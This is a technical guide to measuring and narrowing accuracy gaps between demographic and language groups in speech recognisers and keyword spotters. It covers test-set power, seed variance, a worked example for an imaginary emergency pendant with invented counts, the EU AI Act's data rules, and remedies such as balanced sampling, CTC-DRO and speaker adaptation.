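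This is good evidence that the large gender gap in Fair-Speech partly reflects who took part. It doesn't rule out an effect of gender, because many matched groups were small and their results varied widely in both directions. The researchers also removed speakers with extreme error rates. This can stop one unusual recording setup from dominating a group's average, but it can also exclude people whose speech the system consistently transcribes badly. Reporting results with and without those speakers would show how much removing them changes the results.

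### Variation between training runs

Even a large test set measures only one trained model. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the clips, which are controlled by a number called the seed. Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a recogniser built on a language model, with six seeds on the same 460 hours of LibriSpeech. They also varied how much the system condensed the audio before passing it to the language model.

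For Black speakers, the group with the highest error in Fair-Speech, WER varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. The usual bootstrap interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide, so reporting one run with that interval would greatly understate the uncertainty.

The researchers measured the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest group WER, divided by the overall WER. In nine runs that combined three seeds with three levels of audio compression, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. The seed mattered much less for the gender and age gaps, where it accounted for less than 10% of the variation and compression for about 90%.

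Ordinary validation on held-out LibriSpeech recordings would not have revealed how much the six seeds differed on Common Voice. WER differed between seeds by only 0.04 points on LibriSpeech but by 8.57 points on Common Voice. The seed with the lowest WER on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice.

For ethnicity, the standard deviation of the gap between seeds was 0.108. Two systems trained once each would have to differ by more than

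1.96 × √2 × 0.108 ≈ 0.30

before the difference exceeded what the seed alone could plausibly produce. If the overall WER were 10%, this would correspond to a difference of about three percentage points between the two systems' gaps. The estimate comes from only six runs of one model, so it is rough.

Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it. A developer might compare two systems by their ratios of highest to lowest WER across ethnic groups. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 between those ratios would require five runs of each system with 460 hours of training speech and one run of each with 960. Making three passes through the 460 hours instead of one did not reduce the variation between runs. Several experiments on speaker numbers and the share of women used only one model per setting, so some of their smaller differences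 may also be due to chance.

Repeated training and larger test sets reduce different kinds of uncertainty. Nearly all of the 3,456 Kinyarwanda models in the four-language study were more accurate for women, so chance variation in a single training run cannot explain that result. But every model was tested on the same speakers, so the result could still depend on who those speakers were.

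## Checks to run on the corpus and the model before deployment

A developer can check for accuracy gaps between groups in eight steps. The order matters because there is little point in interpreting a two-point gap before knowing whether the test set could detect a gap that small.

| Step | Input | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe users and conditions | Product plans, population figures | Each group's share of users | Set the pass marks before testing |
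| 2. Count the speech | Clip lists for every split | Clips, speakers and effective speakers by language, gender and keyword | Note groups with very few speakers |
| 3. Examine missing labels | Speaker labels | Share missing, possible range for each group, accuracy on unlabelled clips | Decide how far to trust results for labelled speakers |
| 4. Compare with users | Shares from steps 1 to 3 | A ratio for each group and one overall distance | List groups that need a test of their own |
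| 5. Check that splits are separate | Speaker IDs, voice embeddings | IDs or voices in more than one split, several voices under one ID | Remove the overlap and retrain |
| 6. Find the smallest detectable gap | Test clips and speakers | Formula below | Add test speakers if the result exceeds the acceptable gap |
| 7. Test each group | The compressed model that will ship | Error and its uncertainty by group and combination of groups | Stop if a group clearly fails |
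| 8. Test in the setting of use | New recordings | As in step 7 | Release, collect more speech or withhold the language |

The example below applies these steps to an imaginary pendant for older people that opens a line to a call centre when it detects the word for "help" in German or Maltese. All counts in the example are invented.

### Users, counts and missing labels

The company expects 92% of the pendant's wearers to be 60 or older and 67% to be women. They will call out from various distances, often with a television on. The company requires the pendant to detect at least 90% of women's calls and at least 90% of men's, with the two rates no more than 5 percentage points apart. It accepts some misses because the wearer can call again or press a button. It also fixes the detector's sensitivity at a level that causes few false alarms, since a more sensitive setting would catch more calls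 but ring the call centre by mistake more often.

The next step is to count the clips of the keyword. A product with several keywords needs a count for each one.

| Group | Training clips | Training speakers (effective) | Validation clips | Test clips | Test speakers (effective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German women | 2,600 | 1,100 (420) | 400 | 800 | 400 (400) |
| German men | 5,900 | 2,300 (700) | 400 | 800 | 400 (400) |
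| German, no gender given | 3,500 | 2,900 (1,300) | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Maltese women | 310 | 40 (9) | 60 | 120 | 12 (8) |
| Maltese men | 420 | 55 (14) | 75 | 150 | 15 (10) |
| Maltese, no gender given | 270 | 90 (35) | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The Maltese data contain little speaker variety, as measured by the effective number of speakers, which falls when a few people supply most of the clips. The 310 training clips from women have an effective number of about nine, the same as if nine women had each recorded an equal share.

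A corpus check needs counts for each split, because the total can include clips that no split uses. The English datasheet for Mozilla Common Voice 25.0 lists 1,881,067 validated clips, but the official splits leave out about 700,000 of them.

In the example, 29% of the German training clips and 27% of the Maltese ones have no gender label. Women's share of the training clips is therefore between 22% and 51% in German and between 31% and 58% in Maltese. Both ranges lie below women's 67% share of the users.

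The company also compares results on labelled and unlabelled validation clips. The German model detects 94% of the labelled clips and 89% of the unlabelled ones, so testing only on labelled speakers may overstate its performance. Such a difference is plausible because people who skip the form may take part differently. In Common Voice English, for example, they record far fewer clips each.

Labels and transcripts can also be wrong. Lau and colleagues audited multilingual datasets by asking native speakers of about 40 languages to review 100 random clips per language, checking the dialect, the topic, and whether the text matched the audio. A developer could do the same in an afternoon for each language.

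### Match with the user population

Two simple measures compare the corpus with the users. The representation ratio is a group's share of the clips divided by its share of the users, so 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means half the expected share. The total variation distance covers all groups at once:

distance = ½ × (|c₁ − u₁| + |c₂ − u₂| + … + |cₙ − uₙ|)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the groups' shares of the clips, and u₁ to uₙ are their shares of the users. The result is the fraction of clips that would have to come from a different group for the shares to match. For training clips with both gender and age labels, the example gives these figures:

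| Group | Users | German clips | Ratio | Maltese clips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 60 or older | 62% | 2% | 0.03 | 4% | 0.06 |
| Men 60 or older | 30% | 7% | 0.23 | 6% | 0.20 |
| Women under 60 | 5% | 29% | 5.8 | 38% | 7.6 |
| Men under 60 | 3% | 62% | 20.7 | 52% | 17.3 |

The distance is 0.83 for German and 0.82 for Maltese, so both are very poor matches. Real corpora can be just as far from a product's users. In Common Voice English, people aged 70 or older recorded only 1.2% of the clips whose speakers stated their age.

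The ratio is also needed because underrepresenting a small group has little effect on the distance. If 2% of users have a particular accent and the corpus has no clips of it, this adds at most 0.02 to the distance, but the group's ratio is 0.

Repeating the calculation with effective speakers instead of clips would show whether a group's share comes from a few people. Neither version predicts accuracy, so a poor match is a reason to test that group separately.

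### Speaker overlap and mixed accounts

A few lines of code can find speaker IDs that occur in more than one split. This search misses people with several IDs, so the company also compares voice embeddings between the training and test sets and listens to the most similar pairs. It finds that one of the 12 women in the Maltese test set recorded 60 training clips under another ID. The company removes those clips from training, which leaves 250 clips from women, and retrains the model.

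Comparing clips within each ID can reveal accounts with several users. The similarity cut-off of 0.4 that Farhadipour and colleagues used may not suit another network or language, so a developer should check a sample by ear. Because Mozilla forbids identifying speakers, the developer should test only whether two clips have the same voice, then delete the embeddings.

### The smallest gap the test can detect

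For keyword spotting, the smallest gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, at 95% confidence, is about

smallest gap = 2.8 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the expected detection rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the effective numbers of clips in the two groups, adjusted for correlation between clips from the same person. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the confidence level, and 0.84, for the chance of detecting a difference between the groups.

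The company expects a rate of about 93% and estimates from validation results that the correlation is 0.1. With these values, the German test set has about 727 effective clips for each gender, and the smallest detectable gap is 3.7 points. The Maltese test set has only 50 effective clips for women and 62.5 for men, so the smallest detectable gap is 13.6 points. The company therefore cannot use the Maltese test set to determine whether the model meets the 5-point limit, whatever gap it measures.

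For transcription, the smallest detectable gap in word error rate (WER) is 8.4 points with 50 speakers per group and a standard deviation of 15 points between speakers. This figure comes from rearranging the earlier formula for the number of speakers per group.

Dividing speakers into finer groups makes this problem worse. Two genders, four age bands and five accents give 40 combinations. Even 35 speakers in each, enough to detect a 10-point gap under the same assumptions, would require 1,400 people. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* suggests merging very small groups into an "other" category, but notes that this can hide the results for each group.

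### Results by group on the compressed model

Pruning and other compression can change the gap between groups, so the test has to use the model that will run on the device. The table gives detection rates for the pendant before and after compression, with 95% margins of error for the compressed model.

| Group | Test clips | Full model | Compressed model | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German women | 800 | 95.0% | 92.5% | ±1.9 points |
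| German men | 800 | 96.0% | 94.5% | ±1.7 points |
| German women 60 or older | 60 | 91.7% | 85.0% | ±9.5 points |
| German men 60 or older | 100 | 95.0% | 92.0% | ±5.6 points |
| Maltese women | 120 | 94.2% | 91.7% | ±7.7 points |
| Maltese men | 150 | 94.7% | 92.0% | ±6.7 points |

Compression widened the German gender gap from 1 point to 2. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points, within the company's limit. But the result for older women, who will make up most of the users, is below the 90% minimum and very uncertain.

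The average over all German test clips is 93.5%, but most of those clips come from younger people who will never wear the pendant. If the company instead weights each combination of gender and age by its share of users, the average falls to 87.8%.

Comparing accuracy across combinations of groups, such as age and region, can also reveal gaps that don't show up when each group is checked separately. According to *Responsible Benchmarking*, research on Dutch found that the gap between speakers from Flanders and the Netherlands was largest among children and teenagers and smallest among older adults. But testing many combinations produces false alarms. With 40 comparisons and no real differences, about two would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

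Two further checks help with interpreting a gap. The first is to compare the background noise in each group's recordings and, for transcription, the difficulty of the sentences. The second is to look for differences where none should exist. Voices change little in middle age, so a large gap between neighbouring age bands probably means that the bands differ in some other way. In Fair-Speech, people aged 31 to 45 had the highest error of any age group, but the difference disappeared in a comparison of people who were alike in other respects.

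If some users live in noisier homes, a test of the product should include noisy recordings. The *Responsible Benchmarking* case study left out recordings in which the speech was less than 10 decibels louder than the background, which makes sense for studying voices.

### Speech from the setting of use and the decision

Lin and colleagues use the term "emergent bias" for problems that begin when people use a system in ways its designers did not expect, such as when a model trained on read speech has to handle spontaneous or impaired speech. The pendant's training clips are of volunteers reading sentences into their own devices, so they poorly represent the speech of someone calling for help from the next room.

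The company therefore recruits 150 women and 150 men aged 60 or older who speak German. Each says the word four times at home while wearing the pendant: standing, from another room, with the television on and lying in bed. The company does not use these recordings to train or choose the model.

The pendant detects 558 of the women's 600 calls (93%) and 564 of the men's (94%). If the correlation is again 0.1, the gap is 1 point with a margin of 3.2 points, so the interval runs from −2.2 to 4.2 points. The lower ends of the intervals for each group's detection rate are 90.7% for women and 91.8% for men. The German version meets both requirements and would still meet them if the correlation were 0.3. The weak result for older women in the corpus test may have been due to chance or badly cut clips.

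Maltese has the smaller measured gap on the corpus test, at 0.3 points. But its interval runs from about −10 to 10 points, so the true gap could be twice the limit in either direction. With a test this small, the lack of a statistically significant gap is not evidence of equal accuracy.

The company releases the German version but withholds voice detection in Maltese until it has run the same home test with 300 Maltese speakers. Meanwhile, it sells the pendant in Malta with only the button, so Maltese speakers who cannot reach the button get no help from the device. If no alternative existed, a clearly labelled trial of voice detection might be better than withholding it.

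### Thresholds based on evidence and on judgement

Experiments support some of the rules in this procedure, while others depend on how much error the developer is willing to accept.

| Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|
| No speaker in both training and test | Experiments in which separating speakers raised measured error by 4% to 49% |
| New tests after compression, with most care above 50% sparsity | Experiments on keyword spotters. Gaps can also grow at lower compression in larger models |
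| 35 speakers per group to detect a 10-point WER gap | A formula, with a spread between speakers estimated from one English corpus |
| 95% confidence and 80% chance of detection | Convention |
| Embedding similarity of 0.4 | One research team's choice for one network |
| A minimum representation ratio or maximum distance | Judgement. Gaps can remain when shares are equal |
| At least 90% detection and at most a 5-point gap | Judgement about the harm of a missed call |

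### Independent test sets

A test set from another source can reveal failures that don't appear in tests on a split of the training corpus. Fair-Speech is one of the few such sets with detailed speaker labels. Meta's *Fair-speech dataset for assistant domains* describes 26,471 clips from 593 people in the United States, about 45 each. Meta paid the speakers, who reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, first language, education and economic background. The clips are requests to a voice assistant, such as playing a song or sending a message.

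Ginjala and colleagues treated the prompts as the same for every speaker, but Meta describes the commands as unscripted. People received a topic and chose their own words, so differences in vocabulary could contribute to the gaps between groups.

Fair-Speech is only in English and excludes speakers from Illinois, Texas and Washington. It has no children or older adults, which would make it unsuitable for the pendant even in English. Most first languages other than English have too few speakers in the dataset for firm conclusions. *Responsible Benchmarking* also reports that a test set from the audio company Sonos combines people from South and East Asia in one "Asian" dialect category, and that only a small portion of its speakers have an ethnicity label.

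Test sets that cover many languages may not match how people speak them. Lau and colleagues found that the sentences labelled Cantonese in Fleurs were almost all in standard written Chinese, which is based largely on Mandarin. The Arabic labelled "Egyptian" was nearly all Modern Standard Arabic. The Fula recordings cover only the dialect spoken in Senegal, although the Guinean variety has more speakers. Good results on these sets would be weak evidence of accuracy on everyday speech in Hong Kong, Cairo or Guinea.

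Spelling can also distort the results. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. Lau and colleagues found that a model trained on Bokmål had a WER of 23.8% on Fleurs, which uses mostly Bokmål, and 49.1% on Common Voice, which uses mostly Nynorsk. Most of the additional errors were correct words spelled in the other standard.

### Dataset documentation

Good documentation makes the first five steps much quicker. The Common Voice datasheets are a useful model. For each language, they give the sources of the sentences, the outcome of the votes, the size of each split, and the numbers of clips and speakers by gender, age and accent. They also state the intended and forbidden uses.

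The datasheets leave out several things a developer needs to check for accuracy gaps between groups. The English datasheet does not give the effective number of speakers or break down gender by split or accent, so a developer who wants to know how many Scottish women are in the test set, for example, has to count them in the released files. Lau and colleagues add that Common Voice and Fleurs do not state which dialects each language covers, and they recommend including topics in the machine-readable data.

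The developer should keep a similar record for the finished product, with the results of all eight steps and the date and version of every dataset. Counts from Common Voice soon become impossible to reproduce without a version number.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some of this work will become a legal duty for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Article 10 of the Act, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and reflect the place and setting of use. Several datasets can meet these requirements together, so a provider could combine Common Voice with recordings from users' homes.

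Providers also have to consider where the data came from, what they assume it represents, whether they have enough of it, and what is missing. They must look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. Article 10 sets no minimum number of speakers and no maximum accuracy gap between groups, though technical standards may eventually be more specific. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), providers who follow the published standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding obligations.

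Most dictation, captioning and voice-assistant software is probably outside these rules. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and essential services. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Components that together influence a decision count as one system, so a recogniser built into software for scoring job interviews would probably be part of a high-risk system.

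The draft's examples make some fine distinctions for speech. The European Commission also publishes these examples on its *Essential Services*, *Biometrics* and *Administration of justice and democratic processes* web pages.

| Speech system | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Listens for keywords in an emergency call to help classify its severity | Yes |
| Transcribes an emergency call and picks out keywords without classifying it | No |
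| Transcribes and summarises a benefits interview, with an official present who can check the summary | On the list, but exempt |
| Transcribes court hearings | No, even though errors may affect people's rights |
| Infers callers' emotions from their voices | Yes |
| Checks a resident's voice to open a door | No |

The court example shows that the software's legal category is a poor guide to whether an accuracy gap matters. A witness whose testimony is transcribed incorrectly because of an accent suffers the same harm under any legal category.

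The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The pendant would be a borderline case. If it only opens a line to a person who decides what to do, it does not appear to classify emergency calls. It could still be high-risk under separate rules for certain regulated products, where an AI component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety.

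In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates when the high-risk rules start to apply to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules generally cover systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

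### Demographic data and privacy

Measuring gaps between groups requires information that people may not want to share. A voice recording can identify someone, and labels such as accent, age and gender make that easier. Common Voice English has nine speakers with a South Atlantic accent, from places such as the Falkland Islands and Saint Helena, so adding age and gender could identify one of them. Leaked data on ethnicity or health could also expose people to discrimination.

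The most common checks, by age and gender, do not need the most sensitive data. According to the European Commission's biometrics examples, age and gender are not specially protected categories under EU data protection law, though the ordinary rules for personal data still apply. Data on ethnicity and health, including many speech impairments, is specially protected.

The 2026 amendments add Article 4a, which allows providers and users of AI systems, including those that are not high-risk, to process data in those categories when strictly necessary to detect or correct harmful bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access and reuse, replace names with codes, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period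 ends. The National Law Review reports that EU data protection authorities had called for such limits in a joint opinion before the amendments passed.

A developer can also collect much less personal information by labeling only the test speakers in detail. A few hundred paid volunteers can describe themselves, as in Fair-Speech, and the developer can publish results only for groups large enough that individuals can't be identified. Measuring pitch or speaking rate requires no questions about identity, but it cannot show whether the system works equally well for two ethnic groups.

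These replies are convincing for age and gender in a reasonably large language. They are weaker for ethnicity and disability, and for small communities where a few details identify someone without a name. Some countries also restrict the analysis of ethnic data. In those cases, the developer might work with a community organisation that holds the labels and reports only group results. Collecting no labels would protect privacy, but the developer could not tell whether the people most at risk of poor service are in fact served poorly.

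## Closing a gap that the checks reveal

A gap between two groups can shrink because the model improves for the group it serves worse or because it gets worse for the other group. Only the improvement helps anyone, and the size of the gap alone does not show which has happened. The table gives the typical effect of each remedy in the experiments described below.

| Remedy | What it changes | Worse-served group | Better-served group |
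|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted collection | Adds new voices and recording conditions | Large gain | Little reason to expect a loss |
| More even language sampling | How often each language appears in training | Usually a gain | Small gain or loss |
| Worst-group training | How much each group's errors count | Gain with a corrected method, often a loss without it | Mixed |
| Frequency masking | Hides part of the sound during training | Little change | Slight loss |
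| Automatic speaker clusters | Tells the model which type of voice it is hearing in training | Gain | Gain |
| Choosing the least biased of the accurate models | Which trained model the developer releases | Little change or a gain | Loss |
| Adapting to the user | Adjusts the model to one person's voice | Gain for some groups | Little change |

### New recordings, copies and synthetic speech

The most direct remedy is to record more people from the worse-served group in the conditions where they will use the product. Keren and colleagues trained their recogniser with and without the speech their project had newly collected. For the 13 newly recorded languages that were already in the other training data, adding the new speech cut the character error rate (CER) from 39.5% to 11.5% on test recordings from the new collection. Because the test recordings came from that collection, the model may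 have benefited from familiar recording conditions as well as from new speakers. A developer who records in the setting of use would get both benefits.

Copying existing clips is cheaper but adds no speakers. The imaginary pendant company has 250 Maltese training clips from women, with an effective number of speakers of about nine. If it copies every clip ten times, it has 2,500 clips, but each woman's share of them is unchanged, so the effective number is still about nine. Counting each clip's loss ten times has the same effect on the average loss. Either method gives these women's clips more weight in training, and the model may memorise their voices.

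The opposite approach is to delete clips from the larger group until the groups are equal in size. *EMO-Debias* (2025), a study of emotion recognition from speech, compares this method with others. It discards real voices and can easily make the model less accurate for the larger group without helping the smaller one.

Synthetic speech can add new sentences, but its variety depends on the number of artificial voices. In *GigaAM Multilingual*, Kuzmenko, Maximenko and colleagues (2026) added 6,415 hours of synthetic speech to 864 hours of real Kyrgyz speech for fine-tuning. They used just over 100 voices for Kyrgyz and Kazakh together. They kept a synthetic clip only if an early version of their recogniser transcribed it accurately, which removes faulty clips but may also remove useful difficult ones.

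They then limited how often each type of recording appeared in training, so that synthetic speech would not dominate. Compared with balancing the languages alone, this lowered the word error rate (WER) on everyday recordings from 11.2% to 9.8% for Kyrgyz and from 17.4% to 15.8% for Kazakh. The WER for Uzbek, which had no synthetic speech, barely changed. They did not report results for a model trained without synthetic speech, so how much the synthetic speech contributed is unknown.

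### Sampling languages more evenly

A multilingual training program can draw clips from small languages more often than their share of the data would suggest. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), which describes a recogniser for Chinese dialects, gives a common formula:

share of language i = nᵢ^α / (n₁^α + n₂^α + … + n_N^α)

Here nᵢ is the amount of speech in language i, and α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 keeps the original shares, and setting it to 0 gives every language an equal share. The table shows the effect on two languages with 1,000 and 10 hours of speech in a training run of 1,010 hours.

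| α | Larger language's share | Smaller language's share | Times the model hears each clip in the smaller language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 9% | about 9 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | about 50 |

Very even sampling therefore repeats the same few voices many times, but it can still help a great deal. When Keren and colleagues sampled all corpora equally, and all languages equally within each corpus, CER fell from 26.4% to 21.1% for languages with under 10 hours of speech and from 6.8% to 6.3% for those with over 50 hours.

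But error on audiobooks in major European languages rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. Equal shares also gave a lot of weight to the clean religious readings. A compromise between equal and original shares had a CER of 16.4% on Common Voice, compared with 17.7% for equal shares, so the researchers used it for their final models.

Kuzmenko and colleagues fine-tuned one model on speech in its original proportions and another on equal shares of five languages. The table gives both models' WERs for Uzbek, with 585 hours of training speech, and English, with 26,738.

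| Test | Original shares | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Uzbek, Common Voice | 13.0% | 8.9% |
| English, Common Voice | 19.6% | 21.1% |
| Uzbek, Fleurs | 10.4% | 7.0% |
| English, Fleurs | 8.7% | 10.8% |

On Fleurs, equal sampling turned a small gap in favour of English into a larger one in favour of Uzbek. On Common Voice, English already had a higher error than Uzbek despite having 46 times as much training speech, and equal sampling widened the gap from 6.6 points to 12.2. The amount of training speech therefore does not reliably indicate which language needs more weight.

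Longer training can recover some of the accuracy that large languages lose from more even sampling. *Anuvani-LID* (2026) describes software that identifies which Indian language someone is speaking. A second pass through the data recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. The F1 score for the two smallest languages rose from 0.930 to 0.970. How much accuracy to trade between large and small languages is still "a policy choice", according to the paper.

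### Training for the worst-served group

Worst-group training sets the weights by measured loss instead of by hours of speech. The usual method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), looks for the model that achieves

minimum over models of (maximum over groups of L_g)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. In practice, the program gives each group a weight, q_g. It regularly multiplies each weight by e^(ηL_g), where η controls the speed of the change, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Groups with a high loss gain weight, so the model learns more from their clips.

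This works only if a higher loss means worse recognition. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is often untrue across languages. Many recognisers, including MMS, train with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The probability of the correct transcript is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of matching its letters to the audio, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum.

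For each of these ways of matching, the model multiplies one probability per frame, so longer clips usually have a higher loss. If the model gives the right symbol a probability of 0.99 in every frame, the loss for one way of matching is about 1 for a 100-frame clip and about 5 for a 500-frame clip. Spanish had many long clips in the researchers' data, so group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the best-recognised languages. Training can also remove more of the loss for some languages than for others.

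CTC-DRO compares losses over batches with about the same total length of audio. It also changes the multiplier for each weight to

e^(ηL_g / (q_g + α))

Here α is a smoothing constant, unrelated to the α used for sampling. The new rule increases a group's weight less when that weight is already large. Suppose the losses of two languages stay at 2 and 1. With η = 0.1, group DRO would make the first language's weight more than 20,000 times the second's after 100 updates. With the new rule and α = 0.1, the weights settle at 0.7 and 0.3. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) describes another way to prevent extreme weights, a penalty that grows as the weights become less equal.

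Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned MMS and XLS-R, an earlier multilingual model, on five sets of six languages. They used one hour of speech per language and repeated the test on two of the sets with more speech. The table gives the CER of the worst-served language in four of the 14 comparisons.

| Worst-served language with ordinary training | Model | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
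| Cantonese, more than one hour | XLS-R | 97.2% | 102.9% | 51.4% |
| Japanese | MMS | 90.0% | 62.2% | 57.5% |
| Southern Min | MMS | 60.8% | 86.6% | 56.8% |
| Khmer | XLS-R | 33.2% | 38.0% | 32.2% |

CTC-DRO lowered the highest error in all 14 comparisons, by 3% to 47%, and the average error in 13. It therefore usually helped the worst-served language without harming the others. Group DRO raised the highest error in seven comparisons and the average in all 14.

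The gains from CTC-DRO are somewhat uncertain, because each language had only 10 minutes of test speech. Some of the improvement may also come from how the researchers chose which version of each model to save. For CTC-DRO, they saved the version that most improved the worst language on validation data, but for the ordinary models, they saved the one with the lowest overall loss. A CER above 50% is also still far too high for a usable transcript.

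Worst-group training has had mixed results for accents. Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, fine-tuned models on conversations in 26 English accents. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, group DRO raised the average WER of the largest Whisper model from 26.7% to 33.3%, but lowered that of the medium SeamlessM4T model from 40.5% to 26.8%. Whisper does not use CTC, so the effect of clip length on the CTC loss cannot explain its poor result.

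Combining ordinary training with group DRO and two other methods gave the lowest average WER for all five sizes of Whisper (24.1% for the largest). But the gap between the best- and worst-served accents grew for four of the five sizes.

Worst-group training can also fail when a group has few speakers. If the network memorises their clips, the group's training loss falls to almost zero and the group loses its extra weight, even though the network may still fail on new voices. Lin and colleagues describe another approach, which adds a penalty for unfairness to the ordinary loss. If the penalty is the difference between two groups' losses, the network can reduce it by getting worse for the better-served group.

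### Methods that need no group labels

Many clips have no gender or accent label, so López and colleagues tried to narrow the gaps in their small Spanish wake-word detector without using those labels in training. Their most consistent method, frequency masking, blanks out a random band of frequencies in a fifth of the training clips. This is meant to stop the model from relying on frequencies that vary with a speaker's sex, age or accent.

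They report that masking narrowed the gap by 40% for sex, 84% for age and 40% for accent. The F1 scores they publish for each group imply reductions of about 40% for sex, 60% for age and 3% for accent.

| Group | Ordinary training | Frequency masking |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.983 | 0.985 |
| Men | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| Aged 21–30 (highest score) | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| Aged 31–40 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Aged 41–50 | 0.983 | 0.985 |
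| Central southern Spain | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Northern Spain (lowest score by accent) | 0.978 | 0.978 |

The age gap narrowed almost entirely because the youngest group's score fell. The score for northern speakers did not improve. Women's scores rose slightly, and men's fell by slightly more. With only 47 test speakers, each of these changes is roughly what one extra right or wrong answer would produce. The gaps were also very small to begin with, so the study provides little evidence on whether masking would help with a large one.

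Another method groups similar voices automatically. *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering* (Veliche and Fung, 2023) cut 22,000 hours of public Facebook videos into 10-second clips and used voice embeddings to sort them into 50 clusters. During training, the recogniser received each clip's cluster number along with the audio, except for a random 10% of clips, where it received "unknown" instead of the number. In use, it always receives "unknown", so nobody has to analyse the user's voice to find its cluster.

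This lowered WER for every group tested but didn't always narrow the gaps. On voice commands, women's WER fell from 6.42% to 6.02% and men's from 8.45% to 8.21%, so the gap grew from 2.03 points to 2.19. On recorded conversations, women's WER fell from 10.94% to 10.75% and men's from 17.54% to 15.58%, so the gap narrowed from 6.60 points to 4.83.

Meta's *Improving fairness and robustness in speech recognition* (2023), a blog post about this work, emphasises the gains for accents. Errors fell by 7% for native English speakers from outside the United States, but by only 1% for non-native speakers.

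### Choosing among trained models

A developer who has already trained many models can narrow a gap by switching to another of them. Hutiri and colleagues tried choosing the least biased model among those with a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) within 1.5% of the best. The table compares this rule with choosing the most accurate model, using their results for Google Speech Commands.

| Network and sample rate | MCC, most accurate | MCC, chosen by the rule | Bias, most accurate | Bias, chosen by the rule |
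|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, 16 kHz | 0.877 | 0.872 | 0.012 | 0.00077 |
| Larger, 8 kHz | 0.868 | 0.861 | 0.0098 | 0.0059 |
| Lighter, 8 kHz | 0.778 | 0.775 | 0.041 | 0.0018 |

For the larger network at 16 kHz, the most accurate model scored roughly 0.88 for one gender and 0.87 for the other, while the model chosen under the rule scored about 0.87 for both. The rule therefore closed the gap mainly by lowering the higher score. For the lighter network at 8 kHz, the scores went from roughly 0.79 and 0.76 to about 0.775 for both, so the worse-served gender gained. Choosing the model with the highest score for the worse-served gender would avoid closing a gap only by lowering the other gender's score.

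Luck could account for much of the reduction for the larger network at 16 kHz. Suppose 30 models all have a true gap of 0.012, and the test measures each gap with an independent random error of about that size. The smallest measured gap would then average about 0.0008, almost exactly the reported figure, even though no model was fairer than the others. The models are actually tested on the same clips, so their errors are partly shared, and it would take more models for luck to have the same effect. A developer should choose the model on validation data and then measure its gap on new speakers.

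The developer should also repeat the model selection after compression. Models picked only for low bias had the largest increase in bias after pruning. Some of their low scores may have been luck, although a value close to zero also has more room to rise than to fall. When the researchers applied their rule to larger 16 kHz networks after pruning, the average bias across levels of sparsity was 0.004, compared with 0.014 for the most accurate models. The average MCC was 0.879, compared with 0.885.

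### Adapting to one user

A device can also adjust to its owner's voice. *Personalizing Keyword Spotting with Speaker Information* (Labrador, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a detector of "Okay Google" and "Hey Google". The user says the phrase during set-up, and a small network turns the recording into an embedding of 64 numbers. The detector uses those numbers to scale and shift its internal signals, which requires only about 1% more parameters. The table gives equal error rates, which are measured at the setting where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate.

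| Speakers | Standard detector | Adapted detector |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.93% | 1.88% |
| Under 12, all accents | 3.59% | 3.38% |
| Under 12, India | 3.70% | 2.79% |
| All ages, United States | 3.74% | 3.75% |
| All ages, Great Britain | 0.60% | 0.63% |

The largest gain was for Indian children, while results for British and American speakers of all ages hardly changed. In this case, adaptation mostly narrowed gaps by helping groups with high error. But without a set-up recording, the adapted detector had an error rate of 39.5%. Randomly leaving out the voice information during training lowered this to 2.03%, slightly worse than the standard detector's rate.

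The device can also learn from the user's own examples. In *Boosting keyword spotting through on-device learnable user speech characteristics*, Cioflan, Cavigelli and Benini (2024) kept a trained network fixed and learned a short list of numbers for each new user. With four clips of each of 35 words, this lowered the average error from 30.1% to 24.3%, about as much as retraining the whole network. It needs less than 4 kilobytes of working memory, so it could run on very small devices. They tested only six people and did not compare groups, so the effect on gaps is unknown.

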